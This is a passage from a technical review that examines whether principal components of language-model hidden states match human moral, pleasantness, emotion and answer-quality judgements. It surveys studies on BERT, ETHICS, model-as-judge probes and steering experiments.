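| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The two "killing" rows show that the score doesn't depend on the verb alone. It is less reliable in the other rows, where helping old people is close to neutral and eating meat scores as badly as stealing.

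Older embeddings correlated less strongly with people's scores than BERT's did. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, correlated only weakly. Google's sentence model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, did better, but its scores for more complex actions still did not correlate strongly with people's. Its first principal component explained 12.11% of the variance and its second 7.86%, so no single direction stood out as clearly as in BERT.

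Schramowski and colleagues also tested the BERT direction on 966 pairs of statements that differ in a few words, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. It identified the more acceptable statement in 84.16% of pairs, but they noted that BERT sometimes mishandles negation.

*BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), an early version of the study, gave good actions negative scores, while the 2021 paper gives them positive ones. The difference doesn't matter because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

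### How much depends on the verbs and the embeddings

Schramowski and colleagues checked their choice of verbs by drawing three random sets of 64 from the thousand most common English verbs. For these sets, PC1 explained only 14% to 15% of the variance, and its correlations with the human scores were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The two-feature model predicts this because most of these verbs, such as "transfer" or "estimate", are morally neutral, so a random list has less moral variance and PC1 can track another feature instead. When they used a second list of dos and don'ts that shared no verbs with the first, the first components of the two lists correlated at 0.92.

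So the moral direction is stable as long as someone chooses strongly good and strongly bad actions for the list. The two random sets that reached 0.6 suggest it doesn't depend entirely on the list, although those verbs still appeared in questions such as "Is it good behaviour to …?". Nearly all the rated actions also reuse verbs from the original list, so the correlations of 0.78 and 0.79 are little evidence about verbs outside it.

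The most direct criticism comes from *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues repeated the procedure in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. It worked in all five languages with sentence embeddings, giving correlations between 0.74 and 0.86, but mostly failed when they averaged the token vectors of ordinary pretrained models. In English, the multilingual model XLM-R gave a correlation of −0.30 with averaged vectors and 0.86 after sentence training.

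That training used a dataset in which people had labelled whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. These labels are not moral judgements, but without training on them, PC1 was usually not a moral direction. The averaged vectors may still have contained moral information, but it was not prominent enough for PCA to find.

Hämmerl and colleagues then scored film subtitles and read the translated sentence pairs whose scores differed most between languages or models. Many of the errors came from single words. "Traitors like you!" received a positive score in English, probably because of "like you", while its German translation received a negative one. XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" (pure poison) a score of 0.65, apparently because "Gift" looks like the English "gift". Because they read only the most extreme disagreements, the examples illustrate the kinds of error that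 occur but not how often they occur. When they applied the method to a questionnaire about moral values, they had to remove "not" and "never" from some items to get coherent scores.

They also call a single moral axis simplistic. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were 95% accurate for virtue ethics, which concerns character, but 84% accurate for utilitarianism, which concerns consequences for wellbeing. Probes trained on one ethical framework also transferred unevenly to others, which would be surprising if the model had one general dimension of acceptability. Differences between the datasets may explain part of this, since a supervised probe also learns patterns specific to its training data.

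### The ETHICS pairs and text-embedding-ada-002

Later studies of pleasantness mostly use the ETHICS dataset. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and everyday morality. For the Utilitarianism part, crowd workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the US. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers discarded pairs with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000. A method is right about a pair if it gives the more pleasant scenario the higher score, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

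Freire and colleagues ran PCA on vectors for these scenarios from 14 models. The best-known result comes from text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a text into a vector of 1,536 numbers. Its first component ranked 73.9% of the test pairs correctly. BERT-large, which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on the labelled pairs, ranked 74.6% correctly. With 4,808 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the difference between them is not statistically significant.

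However, BERT-large is a modest baseline. The newer ALBERT-xxlarge scored 81.9% in the same table. The 73.9% is also a selected result from tests of 14 models with five prompts and two ways of comparing scenarios, and it is not typical of them.

Freire and colleagues call the two ways of comparing scenarios single mode and paired mode. For scenarios S and T, the quantities are

single mode: φ(S, T) = P(H(f(S))) − P(H(f(T)))

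paired mode: φ(S, T) = P(H(f(S)) − H(f(T))).

Here f inserts a scenario into a prompt, H gives the model's vector for that prompt, and P normalises the vector and projects it onto the chosen components. A logistic regression then uses φ to predict which scenario is more pleasant.

With one component, P subtracts a mean, rescales the coordinates and takes a dot product with v. In single mode, subtracting one projection from the other cancels the mean and leaves the dot product of v with the rescaled difference between the two vectors. Both modes therefore score the difference between S and T, but they differ in the data used to find v. Single mode fits PCA to individual scenarios, which vary in topic as well as pleasantness, while paired mode fits it to differences, from which any shared topic has largely cancelled.

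On average, paired mode did at least as well as single mode in every model family, but the gain was small, though this reasoning predicts a clear one, and Freire and colleagues had low confidence in it. The 73.9% accuracy came from single mode. An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), reported 73.7% for the best paired setting and only 68.4% for the best single one. It also used some prompts that contained both scenarios, and compared the two possible orders. The evidence that pairing helps is much weaker in the later version.

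The 2024 paper used five prompts. The first was the scenario alone. Two others mentioned pleasantness, one by asking how pleasant the scenario is and one by telling the model to consider its "instantaneous pleasantness". The last two began an unfinished comparison with the scenario, ending in "is better than" or "is more pleasant than".

Most of the prompts performed about equally well when averaged over models. The 2023 version found large effects within individual models, but a prompt that helped one model could hurt another. The 73.9% result came from the first prompt, which contained only the scenario and no indication of what to evaluate.

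Accuracy rose to as much as 81.84% with 300 components, though 10 to 50 were often enough to do well. With multiple components, the logistic regression learns a separate weight for each from the labels, so these results no longer test PC1 itself. Larger models in a family never did worse than smaller ones with 300 components, but larger models in the DeBERTa family (Microsoft models similar to BERT) sometimes did with PC1 alone. This could happen if a larger model represents pleasantness better overall but some other feature grows faster and dominates PC1. Noise is also a plausible explanation, since Freire and colleagues suspected that DeBERTa with few components was only slightly better than guessing.

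DeBERTa's weak results resemble what Hämmerl and colleagues found with ordinary pretrained models. In both studies, PC1 worked best in models specially trained to produce vectors for whole texts, although the models also differ in size and training data.

Freire and colleagues count the dataset as a form of supervision because its makers chose the scenarios. The second ranking added to this supervision by removing many cases where the difference in pleasantness was unclear. As with the 64 verbs, such choices increase the variance of the judged property before PCA. The 2023 version describes the dataset as one of the weakest forms of supervision. It is weak in that it doesn't indicate how pleasant any particular scenario is, but it may determine whether PC1 captures pleasantness.

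### Prompts that name happiness

*Representation Engineering* used the same dataset with LLaMA-2-Chat, a family of chat models from Meta. For this task, its usual template ends with "The happiness of the scenario is". The method takes the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, divides the scenarios into pairs, subtracts one state from the other within each pair, scales the differences to the same length and runs PCA on them.

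The pairs can be random. The difference between two independently chosen scenarios has covariance 2C, where C is the covariance of the individual states, and 2C has the same eigenvectors as C. Random pairing therefore removes only what ordinary centring would, and the main change comes from the scaling, which stops a few large differences from dominating. Pairs that share a topic do remove variance, and the paper reports that they can give better results.

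The paper reports 81.0% accuracy for utility, its name for pleasantness. The same method reached 85.0% for morality, 72.5% for power, 92.6% for probability and 90.7% for risk. Accuracy on utility was much lower when the model was given the scenarios without the prompt, in contrast to the result for bare scenarios in text-embedding-ada-002. One likely reason is that an embedding model learns to summarise a text, while the last hidden state of a chat model is mainly used to predict the next word.

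Another experiment compared PC1 with asking the model to rate each scenario's happiness on a seven-step scale. The researchers repeated both tests with an added sentence in which the user suggests a random rating. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model size (parameters) | Asking | Asking, with a suggestion | PC1 | PC1, with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 80.3 | 57.7 | 79.2 | 67.8 |
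| 13 billion | 78.7 | 66.6 | 80.4 | 71.7 |
| 70 billion | 83.9 | 73.3 | 79.4 | 73.5 |

With the plain prompt, PC1 was on average no more accurate than asking the model. Adding the suggestion reduced PC1's accuracy less than it did the accuracy of asking, especially in the smallest model, but PC1 still lost 6 to 11 points. The scenarios were the same in both conditions, so the projection depends partly on something other than their pleasantness.

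*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 project, used a similar prompt to compare several ways of finding a direction in Llama-2-7b-chat. Logistic regression, which uses labels, classified about 83% of the test pairs correctly. The difference between the hidden states for the words "Love" and "Hate" classified about 78% correctly without any training scenarios. The methods ranked differently in the project's tests of steering and removal. At a middle layer, the directions from most methods, including PCA, were similar, but the one from logistic regression differed from them.

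Random directions reached around 60% accuracy in later layers, after the researchers had chosen each direction's sign so that higher scores meant higher utility. With about 4,800 test pairs, choosing the better sign would raise accuracy above 50% by less than one percentage point. A better explanation is that a random direction overlaps a little with every principal component, and the components with the most variance contribute most to its scores. Suppose PC1 holds a quarter of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over many other directions. Scores along a typical random direction would then correlate with PC1 scores at about 0.36. If PC1 tracks pleasantness, a random direction will too, but less well. The baseline for PCA on hidden states like these is therefore closer to 60% than to 50%.

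### Emotions instead of scenarios

Several studies from 2026 compared whole emotions instead of single scenarios. They typically give a model many stories about each emotion, reduce the hidden states to one vector per emotion, and run PCA on those vectors. Averaging over stories removes much of the variation in topic, so PC1 is more likely to track pleasantness. Psychologists call an emotion's pleasantness its valence, and its intensity, from calm to excited, its arousal.

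*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tested two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each on its own generated stories and on the other's. In all four combinations, the correlation between PC1 and human valence ratings peaked between 0.72 and 0.83, replicating a 2026 result by Sofroniew and colleagues. The direction depended on the stories, and Gemma's stories gave cleaner valence directions in both models.

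*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions, 45 of which had published human ratings. PC1 correlated with pleasure at 0.72, and PC2 correlated with arousal at 0.67. When PCA used only the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer aligned with PC2. The model and vectors were the same, so the choice of emotions alone changed what PC2 tracked.

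*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extended the test to models that process images as well as text. Across 21 combinations of model and source material, the correlation between PC1 and valence ranged from 0.47 to 0.98, with a median of 0.90. But each correlation was calculated from only six emotions, so values below about 0.81 are not statistically significant by the conventional standard.

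### Pleasantness or positive wording

PC1 is the direction along which a model's vectors vary most. When these studies find that it ranks scenarios as people do, pleasantness or something closely correlated with it must therefore be prominent in that model's vectors for that dataset. A supervised probe's success wouldn't show this, because training on labels lets a probe find even a faint feature.

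The correlated feature could be positive wording, since people tend to describe pleasant events with pleasant words. In the earlier two-feature example, a direction that mainly tracked length still classified pleasantness with 75% accuracy, so an accuracy of 73.9% is not enough by itself to establish that PC1 represents wellbeing.

Two results suggest that wording could account for much of the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a simple model on averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, and it ranked 67.9% of the test pairs correctly. Its margin over guessing was three quarters of that achieved by PC1 of text-embedding-ada-002, although the word model, unlike PC1, was trained on labels. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction, which is close to a definition of positive and negative wording, scored 78%, only about five points below logistic regression.

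But some pairs in the dataset contain no words that help rank them. In one pair, somebody forgets to wear a "virus-proof mask" on a visit to a nursing home in one scenario and to a pet store in the other. Ranking these requires knowledge about infection and frail people. A single accuracy for the whole test set doesn't show how well a direction ranks such pairs.

ETHICS has a second test set, Hard Test, which Hendrycks and colleagues filtered to reduce misleading cues. BERT-large, the fine-tuned model that PC1 matched on the ordinary test set, fell to 49.1% on Hard Test, no better than guessing. The word-averaging model fell to 42.6%, while ALBERT-xxlarge still scored 67.4%. Freire and colleagues reported results for the ordinary set. A good score for PC1 on Hard Test would count against the wording explanation, but a bad score would be harder to interpret, because the filtering deliberately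 keeps examples that models get wrong.

A more decisive test uses texts in which the two properties vary independently. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, did this for moral and grammatical goodness with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05 across the 68 sentences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' projections on a moral direction and a grammar direction had a correlation of up to 0.75. At the layer where this correlation peaked, the moral direction tracked only morality, but the grammar direction tracked both.

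Cho and colleagues used labels to find these directions, taking the difference between the means of good and bad examples. The grammar direction passed a check on separate pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, and it seemed valid until they tested it on sentences whose moral content varied. A similar test for pleasantness would need cheerful descriptions of bad events and gloomy descriptions of good ones, such as "My lovely doctor gently told me the cancer had spread" and "The awful pain I had dreaded for years is gone."

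## Correlation studies in which the model is asked to judge

Developers often use language models as judges to grade text, including other models' answers. A judge receives instructions and one or more texts, then writes a verdict. Several recent studies test whether a judge's hidden states match human ratings better than its written verdicts do. Most train probes on labels, but one also tested PCA on 15 models.

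### Why researchers look past the written verdict

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), research on model judges grew because human preference data is expensive. An influential prompt, written for the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the judge to choose the better of two answers to a user's question and to ignore the answers' order and length.

Written verdicts can be inconsistent and often tie. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time. Ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated the preferred answer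 higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same rating in 42.5%.

Model judges can also be inaccurate, especially on matters of taste. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models chose between pieces of creative writing and agreed with the human preference 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. One of them, OpenAI's o3, agreed on 72.0% of the poetry pairs but only 21.7% of the scriptwriting pairs.

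A score computed from hidden states is a real number and involves no random sampling, so it avoids ties and doesn't change between runs. It can also be cheap. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of small models, including one with 1.7 billion parameters, and often came close to a large judge's scores. (The target there was the large judge, so the result says little about agreement with people.)

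The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers also solve the problems of ties and random variation, so these problems alone do not justify using hidden states. Girrbach and colleagues averaged the ratings from 1 to 10, weighting each by its probability. For Microsoft's Phi-4, this raised average accuracy on ten sets of answer pairs from 74% to 80%, equalling the best result from a probe on the same model. A fair test of a judgement direction therefore compares it with answer probabilities, as the PCA study does.

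### PCA on "Choice 1" and "Choice 2"

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the contrast pairs of Burns and colleagues to comparisons between two texts. The method has five steps.

1. Show the model both texts, labelled Choice 1 and Choice 2, and ask which is better by a named criterion, such as coherence.
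2. Add a sentence that states an answer, such as "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice 1". Make a second version that ends in "Choice 2".
3. Record the hidden state of the final token, "1" or "2", at the last layer.
4. Subtract the mean of all the "1" states from each "1" state, and the mean of all the "2" states from each "2" state. Then take the difference within each pair.
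5. Run PCA on the differences and score each comparison by its projection on PC1.

These pairs can be built without deciding which text is better, because every comparison appears with both answers. As with the "Yes" and "No" pairs, step 4 removes what the two versions share and the average effect of the answer word. Maiya and colleagues expected the most salient remaining feature to be whether the stated answer agrees with the model's knowledge. If so, PC1 would capture it without labels.

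The study covered 15 models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), ranging from 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters. All had been trained further to follow instructions, and most also to produce answers that people prefer. This may matter because human preferences had shaped those models before PCA began.

The main alternative was to ask the model directly and compare its probabilities for "1" and "2". Because judges often favour the text in one position, Maiya and colleagues asked each question twice with the texts swapped and averaged the probabilities. They call this calibrated prompting. Like the contrast pairs, it needs two runs of the model per comparison.

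### How well PC1 agreed with raters

On MT-Bench, the reference was the majority vote of a panel of human judges. PC1 reached an F1 of roughly 0.8, about the same as a supervised probe and higher than prompting. The panel's members agreed 80% of the time, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because matching a majority is easier than matching one person. If all raters are equally reliable and make independent errors, 80% agreement means that each rater picks the better answer about 89% of the time, and a new rater would match the majority of three others about 86% of the time. By this estimate, PC1 is somewhat worse than an additional human rater would be.

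The conclusion depends on which figure is used for human agreement. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports 64.6% for the same benchmark, possibly because it treats ties differently. With that figure, the same calculation would put a new rater at about 70%, below PC1.

Maiya and colleagues then used six more datasets. Three concern text quality. NEWSROOM and SummEval contain summaries of news articles, and HANNA contains short stories. People had rated these texts on criteria such as fluency, relevance and surprise. The other three concern common sense. In ROCStories the model chooses the more consistent ending to a story, in MCTACO the more sensible answer to a question about a passage, and in CaTeRS the earlier of two events.

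PC1 agreed with the human labels better than calibrated prompting did for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Within a model family, PC1 from a small model almost always did better than prompting a much larger one.

These gains are more consistent than earlier ones. PC1 was only slightly more accurate than the model's own answers in the tests by Burns and colleagues, and on average no more accurate in *Representation Engineering*. The choice of token may partly explain the difference. *Representation Engineering* read the hidden state just before the model had to answer, while Maiya and colleagues read it after the prompt had stated an answer, and checking a stated answer may be easier for a model than producing one. Maiya and colleagues also expected the gap to narrow as newer models became better at following instructions.

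The sign of PC1 still has to be chosen. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which uses the same PCA method, treats this choice as a separate step. Maiya and colleagues do not state how they chose the sign. A few labels would usually be enough to choose it for directions that agree with raters this well.

Supervised probes, trained on 5,000 labelled comparisons, usually agreed with raters even better than PC1 did. The improvement was larger for text quality than for common sense. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to subjectivity, since people can disagree about how engaging a story is, and labels let a probe adapt to the particular raters. PC1 was also already close to perfect on two of the three common-sense datasets, which left less room to improve. In the Gemma 2 family, supervised probes did better than retraining the whole model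 on the same number of examples.

### The same score from every training set

In the study's most informative experiment, Maiya and colleagues tested transfer between datasets using Llama 3.1 70B. They fitted a PC1 direction and a supervised probe to each of the six datasets and tested each on the other five. The table gives the F1 scores and lists the supervised probes trained on ROCStories or MCTACO separately because their results differ from the rest.

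| Tested on | PC1 from the other datasets | Supervised, from ROCStories or MCTACO | Supervised, from the remaining datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63–0.65 |
| SummEval | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.66 |
| HANNA | 0.70–0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59–0.67 |
| ROCStories | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.87 |
| MCTACO | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.79 |
| CaTeRS | 0.78 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.62–0.75 |

PC1's score depends almost entirely on the test dataset. On news summaries from NEWSROOM, the score is 0.77 whether the direction comes from other summaries, short stories or questions about the order of events. Using a different dataset to find the direction never changes a score by more than 0.01.

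The directions themselves are also alike, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for most pairs, ignoring sign. Hidden states in this model have 8,192 dimensions, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

PC1 seems to encode whether a stated answer fits the question, with the prompt supplying the criterion. All six tasks consist of a question followed by a stated answer. PC1 can't be a direction for quality in any ordinary sense, because a direction fitted to CaTeRS works as well on news summaries as one fitted to news summaries from another dataset. CaTeRS asks which of two events happened first, and neither event is better written or more pleasant than the other.

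The earlier model of contrast pairs shows why this would produce the pattern in the table. For each comparison, let t be +1 if Choice 1 fits the question better according to the language model's internal comparison, and −1 if Choice 2 does. After centring, the difference between the two versions is again 2a·t·u, with u now the direction for "fits the question". If no other feature that flips within the pairs is stronger, PC1 is u for every dataset. The sign of the projection is then t, and the F1 score measures how often t matches the human label. The score therefore depends on how well the language model makes the comparisons in the test set, and not on which dataset supplied u.

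Supervised probes trained on the remaining datasets scored well below PC1 (last column of the table), although people might expect them to do better. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that almost any direction would work, as random directions did to some extent in the experiments on pleasantness.

HANNA offers some further evidence on whether the prompt supplies the criterion. Its stories have separate ratings for coherence, empathy, surprise and other qualities, so the right answer for the same two stories can change with the question. A direction that encoded one fixed property of a story couldn't follow these changes. But the evidence is limited, because a rater who likes a story may rate it highly on everything. A clearer test would use the same texts but ask which summary is less coherent. If the prompt supplies the criterion, the projections should change sign while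 the axis stays the same.

### What follows for the use of labels

Among the supervised probes, those trained on ROCStories and MCTACO did about as well as PC1 on every dataset, while the others transferred much worse. Maiya and colleagues suggest that supervision makes a probe use task-specific information, which moves it away from the general direction. Subjective labels can't fully explain the poor transfer, since the probe trained on CaTeRS, a common-sense dataset, was among the worst.

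A better predictor is how closely a dataset's labels match the shared direction. PC1 scored 0.95 or more on ROCStories and MCTACO, so a supervised probe trained on either learns nearly the same classification. On the other four datasets PC1 scored 0.70 to 0.78, so a supervised probe can reduce its training errors by using whatever else predicts the labels. Those other patterns may be real preferences of the raters, but they often don't apply to another task.

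In these experiments, a supervised probe trained on story endings and applied to summaries worked as well as PCA. This weakens the case for using PCA on tasks that people judge badly. A researcher who distrusts human ratings of summaries could train the probe on story endings, which almost everybody can judge, and those labels would also settle the sign of the direction. Fitting PC1 without labels and using a few ROCStories items to choose its sign would take the least labelling.

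PC1 scores an answer to a question about two texts, whereas the directions for pleasantness in text-embedding-ada-002 score a single text on its own. If a researcher asks about the wrong criterion, the score will be for that criterion. PC1 also can't correct a comparison that the model gets wrong internally.

It remains unclear whether the direction follows the correct answer or the model's own verdict. The two usually agree on these datasets, so transfer results can't distinguish them. PC1 agreed with raters more often than the model's prompted answers did, but removing the direction from the hidden states barely changed how well the models judged.

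### Answers that look better than they are

LLMBar is a benchmark of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the user's instruction. In its adversarial subsets, the wrong answer looks better on the surface. Maiya and colleagues fitted their probes on the ordinary subsets and tested them on the adversarial ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, PC1, the supervised probe and prompting all did worse on the adversarial subsets, but the probes' performance fell much less than prompting's on all but one of them. The pattern was similar in four other models, and the probes' advantage was clearest in the smallest, Gemma 2 2B.

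The drop suggests that PC1 shares some of the judge's errors. If a polished but wrong answer skews the model's internal comparison, PC1 will reflect that. The drop is smaller than the one for prompting, which suggests that some of the error in prompting arises later, when the model turns the comparison into an answer.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested supervised probes on 50 open models, using the adversarial part of LLMBar. The models' own verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, were right 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. Logistic regression on the hidden states was right 84.6% of the time. They used PCA only to compress the hidden states to 48 numbers, which the regression then weighted using human labels.

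Much of that gain could come from answer length, because the shorter answer is the right one in 80% of these pairs. A probe trained on the same kind of pairs can learn to pick the shorter answer without learning anything about instructions. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the part of the hidden states that nine surface features, including length and formatting, could predict. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. About half of the probes' margin over chance remained, although other surface features could still account for some of it.

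PC1 can't learn this shortcut from labels, but the choice of sign could reintroduce part of it. If a direction is right on 45% of adversarial pairs, a researcher choosing its sign on those pairs will reverse it and report 55%. Keeping the sign from the ordinary subsets avoids this and makes a result below 50% meaningful.

Across eight benchmarks, supervised probes improved on the order-averaged verdict mainly where length predicts the labels. A probe that used one number per layer beat the verdict by 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2, but by only 4 on MT-Bench, and it did slightly worse than the verdict on two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a probe on the full hidden states reached 75.6%, against 69.7% for the order-averaged verdict. This gives some support, from a larger set of judges, to the advantage that Maiya and colleagues found on MT-Bench, although the probes here were trained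 on labels.

The supervised probes also transferred poorly, usually doing worse than the judge's own verdict on benchmarks outside their training data. This fits the last column of the transfer table. A probe trained on labels from one dataset learns patterns that don't hold in another.

### Related methods that use labels

*RepEval* (2024) also evaluates text by applying PCA to pairs, but each pair consists of a good text and a bad one. The method uses labels, because someone has to know that the two texts differ in quality before running PCA. Its results are therefore evidence that hidden states contain information about quality, but they don't show that quality is the most salient feature of an unlabelled collection.

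Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state just before a judge gives its rating. The judge saw one answer at a time, and they compared the probe's scores for the two answers in each pair. The probes' average accuracy on ten sets of pairs ranged from 73% to 80%, depending on the judge and the training data. The same judges' ratings out of ten were 66% to 74% accurate, with ties broken at random.

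One version of these probes was trained with answers from stronger models as positive examples and answers from weaker models as negative ones. This is much weaker supervision than rating every answer, since a person only has to know which models are stronger. For all three judges, the probe came within about one point of one trained on preferences annotated by GPT-4. It may have partly learned the style of stronger models, but it also predicted preferences in other datasets.

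The same probes correlated less well with ratings of single answers. For Phi-4, the average Pearson correlation was 0.46 or 0.47, compared with 0.59 when the model was simply asked for a rating. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on a choice between good and bad pushes the scores towards the extremes, which lowers the Pearson correlation because it measures a linear relationship. A test that used only ranks supports this. When each method ranked answers from 22 models, the better of Phi-4's two probes had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with GPT-5 Mini's ranking, compared with 0.38 for Phi-4's own ratings out of ten. PC1 scores could have the same problem, because a direction that encodes whether an answer fits may not encode how well it fits.

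Studies of supervised probes can report very different accuracies on the same benchmark. On JudgeBench, which contains pairs of answers to difficult questions, Girrbach and colleagues report 88% to 90% for probes on Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, while Mukherjee and Sitaram report about 55%, averaged over 50 judges. The studies differ in their models, their training data and whether the judge sees one answer or two, so a probe's accuracy means little without these details.

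The widest comparison is *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark with 95 evaluation settings, including creative writing, summarisation, safety and ten languages. Supervised probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1%, against 70.1% for the best reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) or GPT-5.4 judge without examples. The probes came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average depends on large gains in some areas.

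The largest gain was on creative writing judged by experts, where the probes reached 96% accuracy and reward models only 11% to 15%. Reversing the reward models' scores would have made them right 85% to 89% of the time, so most of the difference comes from the sign, which the probes learned from labels. A direction found without labels could be as informative as the reward models' scores and also rank the texts backwards until someone set its sign. The probes' high accuracy could also reflect a consistent surface difference between the better and worse texts, such as the difference in length on LLMBar.

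Where annotators disagreed about quality, every method in *JudgeBreak* stayed close to chance, at no more than 57%. No direction can closely match inconsistent labels, so a weak correlation on such data is little evidence about the hidden states.

### Finding dimensions of style without labels

*Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) returns to PCA without labels, but uses it to find differences in style. For each prompt, it runs PCA on the hidden states of 30 varied responses, and another language model names the resulting axes. Eight people separately listed the kinds of stylistic changes they would ask for. With hidden states from Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched a change people had listed (precision), and 43.6% of the listed changes had a matching axis (recall).

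The comparison method ran PCA on vectors from a separate text-embedding model. Its precision was only 38.4% and its recall 21.2%, and its axes mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. The hidden states gave clearer axes for properties such as formality and sarcasm. This is evidence that PCA on hidden states can find more than surface features, though the two methods also used different models. The evaluation tests whether people care about the dimensions that PCA finds. It does not test whether people would order the texts the same way along those dimensions, which is what matters for a judgement direction.

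## Interventions and the model's own verdict

Correlations with human ratings can't show whether a direction follows the rated property or the model's own verdict unless the model makes mistakes. They also don't show whether the model uses the direction to form its answer. To test this, researchers change the hidden states, either by adding a multiple of the direction (steering) or by removing the direction (ablation), and observe the output.

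### Support and opposition in Qwen2.5-14B

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, compared PC1 with a model's own opinions instead of people's. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They told the model to answer "A" if it supported the statement and "B" if it opposed it. They then ran PCA on the hidden states of the last token before the answer.

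They had 175 statements on 40 topics but ran PCA on only 134, chosen so that the model supported about half and opposed about half. An even split maximises a feature's variance, so this selection made PC1 more likely to track the verdict. The selection required no human labels but did depend on the model's answers.

PC1 was most similar across two answer formats at layer 28 of 48. There it explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's own choice. No other component had a correlation with that choice above 0.3 in either direction. PC2 seemed to reflect how strong the judgement was.

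### The letter "A" and the first option

Because "A" always meant support, PC1 could be a direction for writing "A" instead of "B", or for choosing whichever option the prompt names first, and the correlation would be just as high. Other tasks in the study help rule out these explanations, though not all rule out both.

| Task | Favourable answer | Rules out a direction for "A" | Rules out a direction for the first option |
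|---|---|---|---|
| Rate support for a statement from 0 to 9 | 9, named last | Yes | Yes |
| Judge a headline's sentiment as M or N | M, named first | Yes | No |
| Judge a fact as "right" or "wrong" | "right", named first | Yes | No |
| Choose between a positive and a negative word | The positive word, in either position | Yes | Yes |

The ratings are the most useful control because they use the same statements as the A/B format. The PC1 vectors from the two formats had a correlation of 0.761 at layer 28, and adding the A/B direction to the hidden states also shifted the ratings, so the direction tracks more than the letters. But the squared correlation is 0.58, which leaves about 42% of the A/B axis unshared, and some of that could still reflect the letters. Swapping the meanings of "A" and "B" in half the prompts before running PCA would have made the letter independent of support.

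### The model's answers and the right answers

Value statements have no agreed right answer, so Lu and colleagues also used 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'". Half were true. The model had to answer "right" or "wrong", and PC1 of the hidden states gave what they call an objective truth axis. In eight models, they measured separately how well the scores in this task predicted the model's answers and the truth.

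| Model | AUROC for the model's answers | AUROC for the truth | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

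In Gemma-2 9B, the scores separate the model's two answers perfectly but separate true statements from false ones much less well, which suggests that the direction tracks the model's verdict. In Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, the scores separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly but predict the model's own answers less well.

The last column helps to reconcile these results. Because half the statements are true, a score that contained only the model's yes-or-no answer would have an AUROC for the truth equal to the model's accuracy. The measured AUROC is higher than the accuracy in all eight models, by 3 points in Qwen2.5-3B and by 38 in Mistral-7B. The scores therefore contain information about the truth that is not in the answers.

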